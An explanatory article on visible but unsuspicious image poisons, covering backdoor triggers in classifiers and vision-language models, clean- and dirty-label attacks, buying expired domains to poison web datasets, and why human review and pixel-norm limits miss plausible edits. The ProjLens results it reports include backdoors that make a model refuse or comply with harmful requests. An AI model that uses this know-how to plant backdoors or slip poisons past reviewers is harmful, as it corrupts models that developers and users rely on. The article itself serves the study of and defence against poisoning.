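# Image Poisons That Are Visible but Unsuspicious to Human Reviewers

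## How image poisoning works and what a reviewer sees

In image poisoning, an attacker alters or selects training images to make a machine-learning model learn something its developers did not intend. Each such training example is called a poison. Most research on the subject deals with alterations too small to see. Other work uses visible changes that look like part of an ordinary photograph, such as a colour cast, a reflection in a window, or a flower beside a dog. These poisons have to affect the model as the attacker intends and get past any reviewer, a person who decides whether a training example stays in the dataset.

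Poisoning attackers act before or during training, unlike those who use the better-known trick of feeding a misleading picture to a finished model. Poisoning is also the smaller field. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) characterises 65 works in detail, of which 11 concern training.

### How models learn from pictures

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers train it on a large set of labeled photographs. For each photograph, the network computes a probability for every label on the list, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the given label more probable. This lowers the loss −log p(label | image), averaged over the training set.

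That formula doesn't depend on whether the label is true, or on which part of the picture the network uses to predict it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) found signs of this in ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In some pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, people considered the military uniform to be the main object. Classifiers still predicted "pickelhaube", probably because uniforms are so common in pictures with that label. This association arose unintentionally, but an attacker can use the same mechanism to create one on purpose.

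A vision-language model takes images and text as input and generates text. It usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small network called the projector converts those numbers into a form the language model can process alongside words, and the language model generates the answer. Each training example consists of an image, a question and an answer.

Visual instruction tuning trains a model on triples of image, question and answer so that it follows requests about pictures. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, with a model named LLaVA. One of their examples is a photograph of people packing luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park, with questions about what type of vehicle it is and what challenge the people face (the answer is fitting all the luggage in). The first stage of training changed only the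 projector's weights. It used about 595,000 captioned pictures, each paired with a request for a brief description as the question and its caption as the answer. The second stage trained both the projector and the language model on 158,000 richer examples. The loss extends the classifier's loss to a sentence by summing −log p(word | image, question, earlier words) over the words of the answer only.

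Three years later, *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) describes the same two stages as typical practice. The model learns to produce whatever is in the answer field, and quite possibly no person ever checked that answer against the image. For LLaVA's second stage, a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from captions and object positions, without the image, and the only human annotation in the process was a few hand-made examples.

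### Poisons, backdoors and triggers

Some poisons make a model worse overall, and others make it fail on one chosen picture. The kind that matters most here creates a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first backdoor poisoning to 2017, when researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels.

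Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, illustrate the idea with dogs and parrots. The attacker puts a yellow sticker on a small share of the training pictures and changes their labels to "parrot". The trained classifier identifies ordinary dogs correctly but classifies a dog with a yellow sticker as a parrot.

In a dirty-label poison, the attacker changes an image's label or text to the intended target, for example by putting a sticker on a photograph of a dog and labeling it "parrot". If the attacker instead puts the sticker only on photographs of parrots and leaves their correct label unchanged, the poison is called clean-label. In both cases, the attacker hopes the model will come to treat the sticker as a sign of parrots.

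Clean-label poisoning is harder to make work because the model can predict the label from the real object, such as the parrot in a picture of a parrot, without relying much on the sticker. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports this problem with poisons that only add the trigger to target-class pictures, and addresses it by altering the pictures slightly to make the real object harder to recognise. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisons but assume a more realistic attacker, one who cannot change the labels. *CBV* (2026) reports clean-label backdoors in four vision-language models, with effectiveness comparable to existing dirty-label methods.

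Two numbers recur in nearly every experiment. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *ProjLens* (2026) gives a convenient set of both for a version of LLaVA. The experimenters added ten poisoned triples for every hundred clean ones, so about 9% of the total, and trained the projector alone. They tried four combinations of trigger and behaviour:

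| Trigger in the image | Behaviour the attacker wants | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole picture | Refusal to answer | 91.8% |
| Coloured patch in a fixed place | A set phrase added to the answer | 98.3% |
| Icon in a random place | Caption for a different picture | 97.0% |
| Oil-painting style | Compliance with harmful requests | 82.0% |

The last type, a semantic trigger, is a feature that has meaning in the scene, such as an object, a colour or a style. Anyone can see that a picture looks like an oil painting, but that alone is no reason to suspect it.

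These were all dirty-label poisons, with the attacker's text in the answer field, and the poisoning rate was high. Not every trigger worked, and with a smaller patch the refusal backdoor succeeded only 1.5% of the time. When a backdoor did work, ordinary testing would often have missed it. The model with the refusal backdoor answered 66.7% of untriggered questions correctly, up from 57.9% before training, because it had also learned from the clean examples. The oil-painting model was the exception and lost almost 18 points on a general test of whether a model reports objects that are not there.

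### Where training images come from

Developers of large models collect training images from many kinds of sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the training set at more than a billion images. They include images from the company's own web crawler, public repositories, and private third-party datasets, as well as synthetic images.

Public datasets can themselves be built from other public datasets. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 200 of them into 24 million training samples with 17 million images. The source datasets came from sharing sites such as Hugging Face, code repositories, project websites, and links to personal cloud storage. Anyone who trains on the result depends on how careful a couple of hundred earlier teams were.

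Contractors are the third source, and with them a person always sees the picture. For one part of *Molmo2*, a family of open models, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators look at small sets of related images and write questions about them. A language model proposed each answer, and the annotator accepted it or refined it in further exchanges. This produced 72,000 question-answer pairs, a small number compared with a web crawl.

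Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call manual curation infeasible for datasets with billions of samples. A rough calculation supports this. In *OpenVeil* (2026), a project that hides people in video before release, one reviewer checked 3,194 frames in about 2.4 hours, an average of 2.7 seconds each. At that speed, one person would need about 375 working years to check a billion images. The 17 million images of *FineVision* would take a little over six, which is expensive but conceivable. Human review is therefore a real possibility for the smaller datasets used in fine-tuning, but hardly possible for the web crawl.

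### From upload to training

Suppose somebody posts a photograph on a personal website with the caption "our dog in the garden". It shows a dog on a lawn beside a yellow flower, and the flower is a trigger.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains on them downloads the pictures later. Carlini and colleagues showed that the owner of an address can replace the picture after the dataset's maintainer has indexed it. Some addresses belong to expired domains that anyone can buy. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control over 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. Earlier experiments had succeeded with poisoning rates as low as 0.001% for some kinds of attack. The researchers knew of no real attack of this sort on a web-scale dataset, and six of the ten datasets they studied later adopted their recommended integrity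 checks. Without such a check, a reviewer who carefully inspected a picture at indexing may have seen a different one from the picture later downloaded for training.

After the download, automatic filters remove corrupted files and duplicates, and a model may rewrite the text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a Chinese vision-language model, describes using a specialised model to write a fuller caption from each web image and its original text. That step may well correct a false caption, but it doesn't change the picture, and a good caption for the dog photograph would simply mention the flower.

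Next, the example becomes a triple. In *FineVision*, scripts paired existing captions with a randomly chosen request such as "Describe this image", and turned class labels into questions and answers. A person may look at the data at this stage. For each source dataset, Wiedmann and colleagues had a reviewer inspect the conversion plan, check a trial run and audit a random sample of the output. The audit checked whether the scripts had carried over the original annotations faithfully and in a suitable format.

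A random sample is likely to miss rare poisons. If the poisoning rate is 0.01% and an auditor opens 1,000 examples, the chance of seeing at least one poison is about 9.5%. In some projects, people do not check the training examples individually at all, so the dog photograph goes into training with everything else. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) describes a dataset in which automatic filters screened every sample but crowd workers verified only the test set.

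Besides being picked by chance, a poison may reach a reviewer if an automatic check flags it as odd. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* treats this as likely for wrongly labelled poisons, because they stand out from the rest of their class. A reviewer who finds a dog labelled "parrot" removes it. If the check flags a clean-label poison, such as a dog labelled "dog", the reviewer sees a correct label.

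### What the reviewer has on screen

ImageNet is the best-documented case. Its makers collected pictures by typing class names into search engines, so each picture came with a proposed label, according to Tsipras and colleagues. Crowd workers then saw a description of one class and a grid of candidate pictures, and selected every picture that contained an object of that class. Several workers saw each grid, and a picture was included only if a convincing majority selected it. The instructions told workers to ignore clutter, so a worker who noticed the flower beside the dog and ignored it would have been following them.

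ImageNet's original annotators did not know what the other classes were, and they let many errors through. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation set with trained annotators and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and 3.8% of the images contained no object from any ImageNet class. These were honest mistakes, and they don't measure how well people spot poisons, but they show that a poisoned image can sit among many ordinary errors. A reviewer who treated every oddity as a sign of attack would have to throw out a large part of an unpoisoned dataset.

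Reviewers of image-question-answer triples have more to read. In *Knowing What Not to Answer*, crowd workers saw the image, question and answer, and judged whether the answer identified the right part of the question and fit the image. They used the image to check the text, and nobody asked whether the image itself was suspect.

Reviewers may not look at each image for long. The median decision in *OpenVeil* took 0.6 seconds, though the reviewer was one of the project's own authors and was checking ready-made boxes around people in video frames, a narrower job than judging a photograph and its caption. This quick review still caught errors of the kind the reviewer was looking for, removing 26 of the 359 boxes in one logged batch of training frames.

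None of these arrangements shows the reviewer an earlier version of the picture, and a reviewer of a web photograph usually cannot know whether one exists. The reviewer has only the photograph, the text that came with it, and a general sense of what such photographs look like. Wrong text can be enough to expose a dirty-label poison. The text of a clean-label poison is correct, so whether it passes review depends on how the picture looks.

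## Invisible, natural and unsuspicious are different standards

Researchers call well-disguised attack images "imperceptible", "natural" or "stealthy", often without distinguishing the three terms. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) showed people one picture at a time, asked whether it was real or modified, and reported the answers as a measure of imperceptibility, although the viewers had no original to compare it with. At least four standards are in use, and they differ in what information the viewer has.

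| Standard | What the viewer has | The picture meets it if |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | The picture and its original | The viewer cannot tell them apart |
| Natural | The picture alone | It passes as a genuine photograph |
| Plausible | The picture with its label or text | It is natural, its contents fit the scene, and the text fits the picture |
| Unsuspicious | Whatever reviewers of that dataset normally have | Reviewers flag it no more often than clean items from the same dataset |

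A simple way to test imperceptibility is to ask people whether two images differ. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, showed 35 people pairs of images for five seconds each and had them click "Identical" or "Different", with some truly identical pairs as a control. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that whether people notice a difference depends on how long they look and how much they want to find one.

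Gilmer and colleagues also define a "non-suspicious" input, but as one that looks real to a human, which is closer to "natural" in the table. *SoK* (2024) restates their categories mathematically, using a human-like judge that classifies inputs as adversarial or benign. The judge takes one input at a time, so even "indistinguishable" no longer involves comparing an input with an original.

Plausibility depends on context. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a flying bird, which suits pictures with a lot of sky but not underwater scenes. One of the paper's own poisons shows a chihuahua with a tennis ball, labelled "Abyssinian", a breed of cat. A tennis ball is reasonable to find near a dog, so the example is natural, but the wrong label makes it implausible.

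### Measuring suspicion

The unsuspicious standard compares two rates:

P(flag | poisoned) ≤ P(flag | clean)

The rate at which people flag a poison should be compared with the rate at which they flag clean images, which varies widely between datasets. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark images as benign or suspicious. Without reference images, people wrongly flagged 48.8% of clean images from MNIST-M, a dataset of handwritten digits on patterned backgrounds. For ImageNet, the figure stayed under 5.5%. A poison that reviewers flag 20% of the time would therefore stand out in ImageNet but not in MNIST-M.

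Many papers report only a fooling rate, the share of judgments in which people fail to tell poisoned from clean images. This can hide how much more often people flag poisoned images than clean ones. *WaNet* (2021) poisons images by warping them slightly. Forty people who had learned how the attack works judged 25 traffic-sign images and their 25 warped versions, mixed together. They were wrong 28% of the time overall and 38.6% of the time on the warped images, so they flagged about 61% of the warped images and 17% of the clean ones. The warped images were therefore far from unsuspicious, although the paper's full title calls the attack imperceptible.

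Fooling rates from different study designs are not comparable either, because the rate expected from guessing depends on the design. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people tried to pick the one poisoned image from a group of five, so guessing would have given a fooling rate of 80%. They did no better than guessing, even after a briefing on what triggers tend to look like. When people judge images one by one as clean or poisoned, guessing gives a fooling rate of 50%.

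Failing to find a difference between two rates doesn't show that they are equal, since a small trial can miss real differences. Fazlija and colleagues handled this with an equivalence test. Participants rated each picture from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and an attack passed only if the data showed that the average ratings of real and modified pictures were within 0.2 points of each other. They tested six unrestricted attacks, which fool already trained models using changes that aren't held to a numerical limit on pixel values. All six failed, and the closest had a gap of 1.1 points. The same test would work for a reviewer's decision to keep or discard a picture, with a margin in percentage points. It would only need to check that reviewers don't discard poisons more often than real pictures by more than that margin, because an attacker loses nothing if a poison looks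 more genuine than the real pictures.

### How an invisible or plausible change can still draw suspicion

Invisible noise does not hide a wrong label, such as "parrot" on a photograph of a dog. An invisible change is enough to avoid suspicion if the label stays correct and the attacker starts from a typical picture in the dataset, because people who cannot tell two pictures apart side by side have no grounds for flagging one more than the other. If the attacker starts from a strange picture, the altered version will look strange too.

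A natural picture can become suspicious when a reviewer compares it with its text, even if both look normal separately. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by a contradiction between the words and the image, such as "red" in the text beside a picture of a white curtain. The backdoored models generally misbehaved on fewer than 0.5% of inputs where the words and image agreed, so the word alone did not trigger the backdoor.

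A plausible picture may still be rare in its dataset. A reviewer of dashcam footage would probably remove a faded family portrait with a correct caption, though the same portrait would surprise nobody in a collection of web photographs.

### The argument from the missing original

The case for visible poisons rests on a short argument:

1. Reviewers of training data do not see the original picture.
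2. Without the original, they can judge only whether a picture is plausible.
3. So a large change can pass review, provided that the result is plausible.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) start from the same observation in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*. They write that most attack papers treat stealth as the lack of an obvious difference between a poisoned image and its benign version, but that nobody compares the two in an actual attack. Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar point about inputs to trained models. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

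Reviewers usually lack the original image, but the dataset's owner may have kept the files, or at least a cryptographic hash of each one, which is a short fingerprint of the file's exact contents. Carlini and colleagues note that comparing hashes catches every change, including harmless ones such as a website resizing its images. Two face datasets in their study came with hashes, but nearly all the third-party download tools did not check them.

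Having something to compare an image with may not help much, because so many web images change that a difference is weak evidence of an attack. Carlini and colleagues checked LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned web images, nine months after its release. The raw files no longer existed, so they compared numerical summaries of the pictures and found that 183 million, nearly half, had changed. They examined a few thousand of the websites involved and found none that looked malicious.

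Near-duplicates are another exception. If an attacker edits a popular photograph, the same dataset may also contain an unedited copy, and anyone who saw both would notice the edit. A filter that drops one of the two copies would remove this evidence. If the attacker took the photograph and never published the original, reviewers would have no unedited copy to compare it with.

The claim that reviewers without the original can judge only plausibility is harder to assess. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing it. They collected about 30,000 judgments, mostly from senior and graduate computer science students, on pictures from 20 published attacks and six datasets. Each participant worked under one of three conditions:

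| What the viewer had for comparison | Attack pictures flagged | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| Three clean pictures from the same dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% |

Taking away the original made people worse at the task, mainly because they accused more clean pictures. They still flagged most of the attack pictures, since many of those looked wrong by themselves. One attack stamped a square pattern on the image, and people flagged it about 99% of the time in all three conditions. A colour filter from Instagram behaved as the argument predicts, with 98.6% of viewers noticing it beside the original and only 33% to 39% flagging it otherwise. (Part of that drop may come from the question, because viewers with the original had only to say whether two pictures looked identical.)

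A few clean examples roughly halved the false accusations in the trial, so reviewers also use what they know about the dataset, and "only plausibility" is a little too strong. They might recognise a famous building that has changed colour, or spot a smeared edge around a pasted object.

The filter is still not a clear example of a visible but unsuspicious change. Viewers flagged filtered pictures more often than clean ones, perhaps because several of the datasets consisted of tiny digits and traffic signs, where people would not expect a photo filter. A trial by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence. They used a generative model to add harnesses to photographs of dogs, mixed ten of the results with ten real photographs of dogs in harnesses, and asked 40 people to find the poisons. People flagged 41.5% of the poisoned pictures and 44.0% of the real ones, so the added harnesses, though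 easy to see, did not make the poisoned pictures more suspicious than the real ones. However, the trial was small, and all its clean pictures showed harnesses too. A reviewer would compare the poisons with pictures of dogs in general, most of which presumably show no harness.

Large changes can look unsuspicious, but many don't, as the six failures in *SCOOTER* show. One of the six, a recolouring attack called cAdv, had done well in an earlier trial by its inventors. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), people saw each altered picture beside its original for three seconds and had to choose the realistic one. They chose the altered picture 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *SCOOTER*, pictures from the same attack averaged −1.67, near "definitely modified". Fazlija and colleagues had aimed it at a classifier specially trained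 to resist small changes, which may have forced stronger and uglier recolouring. The same method can therefore produce plausible pictures in one setting and garish ones in another, so people have to judge the actual pictures.

### Hard cases

An old-photo filter fades the colours and adds a yellow tint, so it changes nearly every pixel and is easy to see. The result is natural because people post such pictures, and it is plausible with a caption about a family picnic. Whether it is unsuspicious depends on how many other pictures in the dataset look like that.

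A red flower added beside a dog is visible but can look natural if the editing is good. Wang and colleagues used this trigger and found that the flower could look unrealistic in pictures of vehicles. They also changed the labels of their poisoned dog pictures to a single target breed, so a reviewer who knows dogs could reject a natural-looking picture because of its label.

Fazlija and colleagues note that a background wall looks natural in many colours but a sky in only a few. Purple is borderline for a sky because some sunsets are purple. A picture with a purple sky may pass review if it has long shadows and a caption that mentions the evening, but the same change fails in a picture with a midday sun.

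Faint noise added to a whole photograph may be visible only where the sky is smooth. Göpfert and colleagues found that people notice such noise in uniform regions but struggle to see it in complex ones, such as edges and dense detail. The noise is not imperceptible, because a viewer with the original would see the difference in the sky. The picture may not be natural either, although a hurried reviewer could attribute the grain to a cheap camera. It is probably more suspicious than the picture with the old-photo filter, even though its pixel values have changed much less.

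The last case is an unedited photograph of a beach that an attacker chose because it contains a surfboard. Imperceptibility doesn't apply because there is no edit to notice. The photograph is natural, and with a true caption it is also plausible. Wang and colleagues mention earlier attacks of this kind, which used photographs of cars that already had a racing stripe. The supply of suitable pictures limits the attacker, but the individual pictures have no faults for a reviewer to find, so only the selection as a whole could be suspicious.

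### One picture and five hundred

One picture of a dog with a red flower is ordinary, but five hundred of them in one dataset are odd, even if each would pass review by itself. A reviewer would suspect a single picture because of what is in it, and a set because of how often something appears across its pictures.

Poisoned images can look unsuspicious one at a time but suspicious together. Suppose, hypothetically, that a dataset has 10,000 clean photographs of dogs, one in 200 of which includes a red flower, and an attacker adds 500 more dog photographs with red flowers. A reviewer who looks at 100 dogs at random would expect about five flowers, compared with an average of 0.5 in clean data. A clean batch of 100 would contain five or more only about once in 6,000 tries. This is strong evidence, but only for a reviewer who sees the pictures together and thinks to count flowers, which nobody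 can do if each picture goes to a different reviewer.

This evidence remains even if each picture is more convincing, and too much uniformity adds to it. Xiang and colleagues point out that if every poison has the same object in the same place, a simple check on the distribution of pixel values could reveal the attack. Varying the flower's shape and position defeats that check but doesn't change the count.

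However, an unusual count doesn't prove an attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. They call the poisoned dataset "entirely plausible", though they admit the pictures are only somewhat realistic. Untouched data can contain similar associations. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and in another dataset antlers make pictures of other things more likely to be classified as "deer".

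Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a naturally occurring feature. A reviewer who notices all the flowers has found a pattern a model could learn, but still doesn't know whether anyone put it there on purpose. Automated searches for such patterns face the same difficulty.

### Hiding the poison and hiding the trigger

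A backdoor attacker may have to avoid raising people's suspicion both when reviewers inspect the training data and when the trigger is shown to the trained model. Xiang and colleagues treat both as requirements, but the images and the people who see them can differ between the two stages.

Poisoned images can look suspicious even when they don't contain the trigger. Liu and colleagues tested Hidden Trigger, a clean-label attack in which the trigger appears only when the backdoor is used. The poisons contain faint noise instead, which made them look suspicious. Viewers flagged images from noise-based backdoors of this general type 70% to 80% of the time.

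When an attacker presents an image to the trained model, there may be no human watching. Gilmer and colleagues describe a thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone through its face recognition. The image can look as strange as the thief likes because nobody is watching. They contrast this with a guarded entrance, where a disguise has to fool the camera and also look like a real face to the guards. A backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses would suit the guarded entrance better than one triggered by a bright printed square, which would work only where nobody was looking.

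The argument that a reviewer has no original to compare against can also fail when the model is in use. A reviewer of web photographs has never seen the garden where the dog was sitting, but the dog's owner has. If somebody added a red flower to the photograph before it reached the model, the owner might well notice, however natural the flower looked. A real flower on the lawn would avoid that problem, since the photograph would then be accurate.

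## Why limits on pixel change miss this route

Researchers who study altered images usually limit how much an attacker may change the pixel values. They developed these limits for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a trained model answer wrongly, and later applied them to poisons. A colour cast or an added flower usually far exceeds the limit, so a defence designed around it does not guarantee protection against either.

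### Measuring the size of a change

A colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. Image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the original picture x from the altered picture x′ gives the change, δ = x′ − x, which is a list of the same length. A norm turns that list into a single number. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines the three that researchers use most for images:

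- L0 is the number of pixels that changed, by whatever amount.
- L2 is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do. In the norm-bounded threat model, the attacker receives a picture x and may replace it with any x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the norm bound. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a typical rule from this research, which lets the attacker move each pixel by at most 8/255.

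A limit on pixel change is useful mainly because it settles the right answer in advance. If an attacker swaps a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog and the model answers "dog", the model is correct, so researchers need altered pictures that still show a cat. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state the assumption behind the limit, that a small enough change does not alter the true class. Under that assumption, an experimenter can generate thousands of altered pictures and reuse the original labels without anyone checking the pictures.

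The preference for L-infinity has a less solid basis. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces it to the idea that digital devices round off tiny differences, and calls the choice "reasonable but arbitrary". Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, offers a better argument, using handwritten digits. A 7 and a 9 can be closer in L2 distance than a digit and a noisy copy of itself, so an L2 limit that allows the noise might also let an attacker turn one digit into another. The same 7 and 9 are 0.996 apart in L-infinity distance, almost the maximum.

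Researchers also kept using limits on pixel change partly out of habit. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) recalls that several early papers never defined "close", and thinks his own 2017 paper, whose attack worked for all the common norms, helped make them standard. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) still calls attacks under an L-infinity limit "the field-standard threat model".

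### Four changes to one photograph

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The L2 distance is at most the L-infinity distance multiplied by the square root of the number of values. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this inequality to convert one kind of limit into another. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 388 × 8/255, or about 12.2. Noise that moves every value up or down by the full 8/255 reaches that maximum.

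| Change | Pixels changed | L2 | L-infinity | Within 8/255? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8/255 up or down on every value | 100% | 12.2 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Brightening every value by 20/255 | 100% | 30.4 | 0.08 | No |
| Object of 40 by 40 pixels that moves each value by 0.5 | 3.2% | 34.6 | 0.5 | No |
| Moving a black-white edge sideways by one pixel | 0.4% | 25.9 | 1 | No |

The calculation for the brightening is the same, with 20 in place of 8, and assumes that no value is so close to white that the change would push it past the maximum. The object covers 1,600 pixels, or 4,800 values, so its change measures √4,800 × 0.5, or about 34.6. The edge runs the full height of the picture, so moving it turns 224 pixels, or 672 values, from white to black, and √672 is about 25.9.

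All three changes that break the limit may look ordinary. A slightly longer exposure would brighten a photograph in much the same way, and the object could be a flower on a lawn. Hardly anyone would notice the moved edge, even beside the original, yet that change has the largest L-infinity norm possible. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that moving a whole image by one pixel is subtle to people but, for most images, a large change in any of these norms.

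The noise is the only change in the table that stays within the limit, and it may look the worst. Norms don't measure how a change is arranged. Raising every value by 8/255 gives the same L0, L2 and L-infinity as raising a random half of them by 8/255 and lowering the rest by the same amount. The first change makes the picture a little lighter, while the second pushes neighbouring values up to 16 levels apart, creating grain that can show in a clear sky. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) makes the related point that the same L1, the total size of the changes, can be concentrated in a few values or spread across many, with very different visible results.

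A small norm is therefore not enough for an image to pass review. The norm also does not measure changes to the label, so relabelling a picture of a dog as a parrot leaves every norm at zero.

A change also does not need a small norm to avoid suspicion. The harnesses that Wang and colleagues added to images of dogs drew no extra suspicion in their trial, although a harness changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255. When an attacker selects an unedited photograph, there is no change to measure.

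### The criticisms of 2018

Three papers from 2018 made the main objections, all about attacks on finished models. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked whether a small norm is necessary or sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

An altered picture can look much like the original even when its pixel values have changed a lot. In one example, researchers slightly rotated and shifted two pictures, one of a dog and one of a horse. Each picture had 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. To a person the altered versions looked much like the originals, but at least 3,010 of the values had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of 1.

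Researchers ran three online studies with 399 people in total to show that a small norm isn't sufficient. Participants saw small pictures and chose one of ten labels for each. Some saw ordinary pictures, some saw pictures altered to fool only a classifier, and some saw pictures altered by a similar amount to fool people too.

| Size of the change | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct on pictures altered to fool the classifier | Correct on pictures altered to fool both |
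|---|---|---|---|
| L0: just under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The 3% comes from handwritten digits in which a member of the team changed a few strokes by hand until each looked like a different digit. The other two rows are weaker evidence against the usual limits than they seem. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 is 25.5/255, more than three times the 8/255 of the worked example, and an L2 distance of 6 is also large for such a small picture. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people. They also measured whether people named the object correctly, and someone can recognise a dog while thinking that the picture looks doctored.

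Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker received a random picture and could change it only within a norm bound. They objected to these rules and knew of no applied work that had used them to secure a real system. Many papers justified the rules with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but such an attacker could knock the sign over instead. Gilmer and colleagues proposed rules drawn from real situations. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright check, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Visible poisons fit best under their rule for non-suspicious inputs, which need only look real.

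*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a prize contest based on this objection. Defenders would submit a model that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any picture, without a starting image or norm bound. An attacker won if every human judge agreed that the picture was clearly a bird and the model confidently answered "bicycle", or the reverse. The first model to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. The judges would decide only what the picture showed, so a garish purple bird would count as a valid attack even if any reviewer of training data would reject it.

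### What became of the proposals

The critics included people who had helped to set the standard. Goodfellow, an early advocate of L-infinity, co-wrote both the Gilmer and the Brown papers, and Carlini co-wrote the latter. Even so, in November 2026, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* still described L-infinity, L2 and L0 limits as the common constraints.

The bird-or-bicycle contest seems to have stalled. Its warm-up used three fixed attacks, two that add small noise and one that rotates and shifts the picture. A standard network trained on ImageNet, allowed to skip a fifth of the pictures, got 92.2% right against the rotations and shifts but only 1.6% against one of the noise attacks, so doing well against one kind of change doesn't mean doing well against the other. An entry from December 2019 scored 100% on everything. The *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* project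 page says that the organisers are checking that entry and preparing the full contest, but it reports no results from the full contest. A perfect warm-up score would be weak evidence of robustness to other attacks anyway, because Brown and colleagues had expected some defences to be tailored to the fixed ones.

One of Sharif and colleagues' two practical suggestions was to set a separate limit for each picture. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022) did this in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, and came first among 1,559 teams in a 2021 contest for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet. Their entry still added noise under an L-infinity limit, but used the smallest limit that seemed likely to work on each picture. This careful version of the old method beat contestants who were free to change anything, at least under the contest's scoring, which rewarded both fooling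 the model and image quality.

The other suggestion was to test altered pictures on people, which researchers have done inconsistently. Fazlija and colleagues reviewed the literature on unrestricted attacks and found that many papers did not assess image quality at all and many others relied on automatic scores.

### What defences promise inside the limit

Three kinds of defence rely on changes being small. In adversarial training, developers repeatedly generate altered pictures within the norm bound during training and teach the model to give them the original label. The resulting protection is empirical, in that the model resists the attacks people have tried. Certification goes further and proves, for a particular picture x, that

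f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the model's answer. Noise removal works on the input instead. It smooths or compresses the picture before the model sees it, in the hope of wiping out faint patterns while keeping the objects.

When a change exceeds the bound, there is no longer a reason to expect any of these defenses to work. Adversarial training trained the model only on pictures inside the bound. A certificate for 8/255 doesn't cover the brightening of 20/255 in the worked example, so the model may well classify the brighter picture correctly, but this hasn't been proved. Noise removal has to keep flowers, reflections and warm evening light to avoid ruining ordinary photographs, so it also keeps the attacker's flower.

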